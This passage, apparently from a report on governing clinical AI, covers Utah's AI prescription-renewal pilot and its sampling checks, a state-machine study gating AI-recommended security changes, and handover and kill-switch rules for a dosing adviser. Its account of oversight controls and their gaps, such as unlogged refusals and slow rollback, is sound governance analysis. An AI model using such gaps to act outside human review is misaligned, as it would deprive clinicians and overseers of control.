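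A chatbot that offered therapy by itself would break this law even if tests showed that every reply was as good as a therapist's. That makes the rule easier to enforce than one based on quality, but people with no access to a therapist may lose useful help. The law exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so a company may be able to comply by changing its marketing but not its advice. When a therapist approves an AI system's recommendations, the protection depends on how carefully the therapist reviews them.

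Utah has instead given AI systems limited permission to act. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and professional licensing division made an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI renews prescriptions. The agreement lasts 12 months from signing (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic Final Agreement*, 2026), and Drug Topics (2026) dates the signing to late 2025. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law do not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

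The system goes beyond decision support because it can send a renewal straight to the pharmacy, but its authority is narrow. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, it can issue refills of 30, 60 or 90 days for chronic conditions, and only for drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. The AI Institute for Gastroenterology's *Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* adds that the pilot excludes controlled substances and that the system refers clinical concerns to a clinician.

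Physicians must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system can act alone, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. After that, they check a random sample of about 10%. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without an error would still be compatible with an error rate as high as about 1.2%. If a fault affected 20 later renewals, there would be about a 12% chance that the sample included none of them (0.9²⁰). These checks seem defensible for routine refills where an error would have mild consequences, but weak for a drug where one wrong renewal could cause a stroke.

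The pilot led to a dispute over who should set its limits. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board sent the state a letter of concern. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). According to Hooper Lundy, the board argued that it was best placed to judge whether a refill meets the standard of care. The AI office declined to suspend the pilot and found that it was "operating safely at the standard of care".

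The office has the legal power to grant the waiver, but it lacks the board's medical expertise. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, the office's director, Zach Boyd, said that his department "draws and redraws those lines all the time". Experience in moving professional boundaries doesn't teach the office whether a particular refill is safe, so its case would be stronger if the board had helped write the criteria for suspension.

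In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records. Access could determine whether a check works for a drug like edoxaban, because a system without the record cannot find the date of the last kidney test unless someone supplies it.

By October, Utah's experiment had grown to include pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). State law allows these agreements to specify what a company owes if something goes wrong. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* lists restitution to users, time to correct violations, and civil fines among the possible terms.

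| Rules | What they mainly regulate | Effect on one recommendation | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Articles 9, 14 and 15** | The product and the reviewer's means of control | No direct limit, but a person must be able to override it | Duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| **FDA guidance** | The product | Its form, urgency and audience help determine whether the software is a device | Final but not binding |
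| **Illinois therapy law** | The recommendation and the reviewer | A licensed professional must approve it | In force since August 2025 |
| **Utah pilot** | The product's authority, and the reviewer in the early phase | The system may renew some existing prescriptions | Other companies have joined since the first agreement |

None of these four sets of rules mainly regulates how a developer trains its model.

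### Changing a rule safely

If the hospital group cuts its limit on kidney tests from twelve months to six, it should record who is responsible for the rule, why they changed it, which version it replaces, how they tested it, and what would make them change it back. Otherwise, a doctor who asks why the system blocked a dose last Tuesday may find that nobody knows which limit applied that day. Ko (2026) argues in *From principles to practice* that general principles for healthcare AI need to become auditable controls of this kind, including version management and clear task boundaries.

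*State-Machine Governance of Adaptive Enforcement* (Agbedo and Qu, 2026) tests a formal way to control the changes an AI system recommends to a network's security policy, such as blocking suspicious traffic. A state machine, a program that allows only listed moves between listed states, determines whether each change can take effect.

One program has three states, called Monitor, Alert and Enforce. The AI cannot make a change by itself. Before each move between states, the program checks who is asking, what evidence they have and whether the rules permit the move. Afterwards, it checks that every connected security system has changed, and restores the previous state if any has not.

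Agbedo and Qu ran 36 scripted scenarios twice, once with the state machine and once with a simulated operator following a less formal procedure. They scored each run from 0 to 1 as follows:

control = (traceability + accountability + completeness of records + reliable rollback) ÷ 4

The state machine averaged 0.972 and the simulated operator 0.720. The state machine did better in 26 scenarios, equally well in nine and worse in one. Traceability, the ability to reconstruct what happened, improved most, from 0.472 to 0.972.

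The averages imply that the state machine got full marks in 34 scenarios. Its two failures are probably more useful to a hospital. In scenario S-024, an unauthenticated user tried to move the system from Alert to Enforce. The state machine correctly refused but kept no record of the attempt, so it scored zero on all three measures of record-keeping and 0.25 overall. A hospital that recorded only the doses its system approved would have the same gap and could not trace harm caused by advice the system withheld.

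In S-036, the researchers slowed a simulated connection. The state machine started to undo the change but took 121 seconds, just over twice the permitted 60, and the simulated operator took 144 seconds. A hospital that withdraws a faulty rule might also have to wait for the slowest ward computer to update, and until then different wards would follow different rules.

The study is weak evidence that such a system makes safer decisions. The operators were scripts, the security systems were simulations, and the two procedures had partly different scoring rules, which could explain some of the gap. Three of the four measures also give credit for record-keeping, so a well-documented bad decision could get full marks. Agbedo and Qu say their results do not show that the system is ready for real use. The study does give a hospital two things to test before relying on its own controls: whether refusals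 leave a record, and how long a rollback takes when part of the network is slow.

### Handing a case back to a clinician

The hospital also needs rules for when the adviser must stop and when it may start again. The University of York's *Handling change during operation* covers AI that acts in patient care, for instance by adjusting an insulin infusion. It recommends that hospitals define several things in advance, most of which also suit a dosing adviser:

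- A **soft limit** warns that a handover may be coming. When a creatinine result is nine months old, for example, the system could ask the ward to order a new one.
- A **hard limit** is one the system must never cross, such as giving no edoxaban dose once the result is more than twelve months old.
- The **transfer state** covers what the system does while it waits for a clinician to take over, and how long it may wait.
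- The **safe state** covers what it does after the handover, such as switching off or staying on standby.
- The **re-engagement criteria** specify what must happen before it can resume, such as a new kidney test and a pharmacist's approval.

One of York's options for the transfer state is to return to the last output known to be safe. That can make sense for an infusion pump, but the adviser's last safe output might be the 60 mg dose it recommended fourteen months ago. A message that the dose is pending a kidney test would be safer.

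The hospital can use the same scheme to suspend the whole adviser. It might do so if pharmacists found two serious dosing errors in a week, and restore the adviser only after the owner had found the cause and a corrected version had run silently on new cases. Someone with the authority to suspend it must be on duty at all times. Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reports that hospital technology leaders now design this control before launch. The hospital also needs a fallback for when the adviser is suspended. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a compliance guide, warns about stop controls that halt a system but leave it in an unsafe state.

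The University of York also recommends keeping a log that lets a clinician understand the situation quickly, rehearsing handovers, and reviewing handovers that caused or nearly caused harm.

### Local rules and shared standards

Local control has serious drawbacks. If each hospital sets its own limits, the edoxaban patient might get a dose at one hospital and a delay at another for no medical reason. A small hospital may not have anyone who can write and test good rules. Vendors could also use local control to avoid blame for a wrong dose by citing the hospital's settings, while the hospital could blame the model. Article 14 leaves vendors some room to do this, since a provider can meet part of its duty by identifying measures for the hospital to carry out.

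The same settings can protect patients better at one hospital than at another. With Epic's second sepsis model, for example, hospitals needed very different alert thresholds to catch the same share of cases. A shared standard could set the share of cases every hospital should catch and let each one find the threshold that achieves it. Limits that depend on the drug, such as the kidney function below which edoxaban is not recommended, should be the same everywhere. Small hospitals could adopt a professional body's default rules and depart from them only for a recorded reason.

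Good records can make it harder to shift blame. The vendor has to explain the error if the log shows that the hospital's rule was sound but the vendor's software gave it the wrong test date, while the hospital has to explain it if the log shows that the hospital had switched the check off. The accuracy figures that Article 15 will require vendors to declare should also help, because a hospital can compare them with its own results.

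Records will not settle every case. Sometimes the model gives bad advice that no one thought to write a rule against, and the hospital and the vendor can each reasonably say the other should have foreseen it. The vendor may also control the logs and know about similar failures at other hospitals that this one is unaware of. A hospital should therefore secure access to the logs and to information about such failures before it signs the contract.
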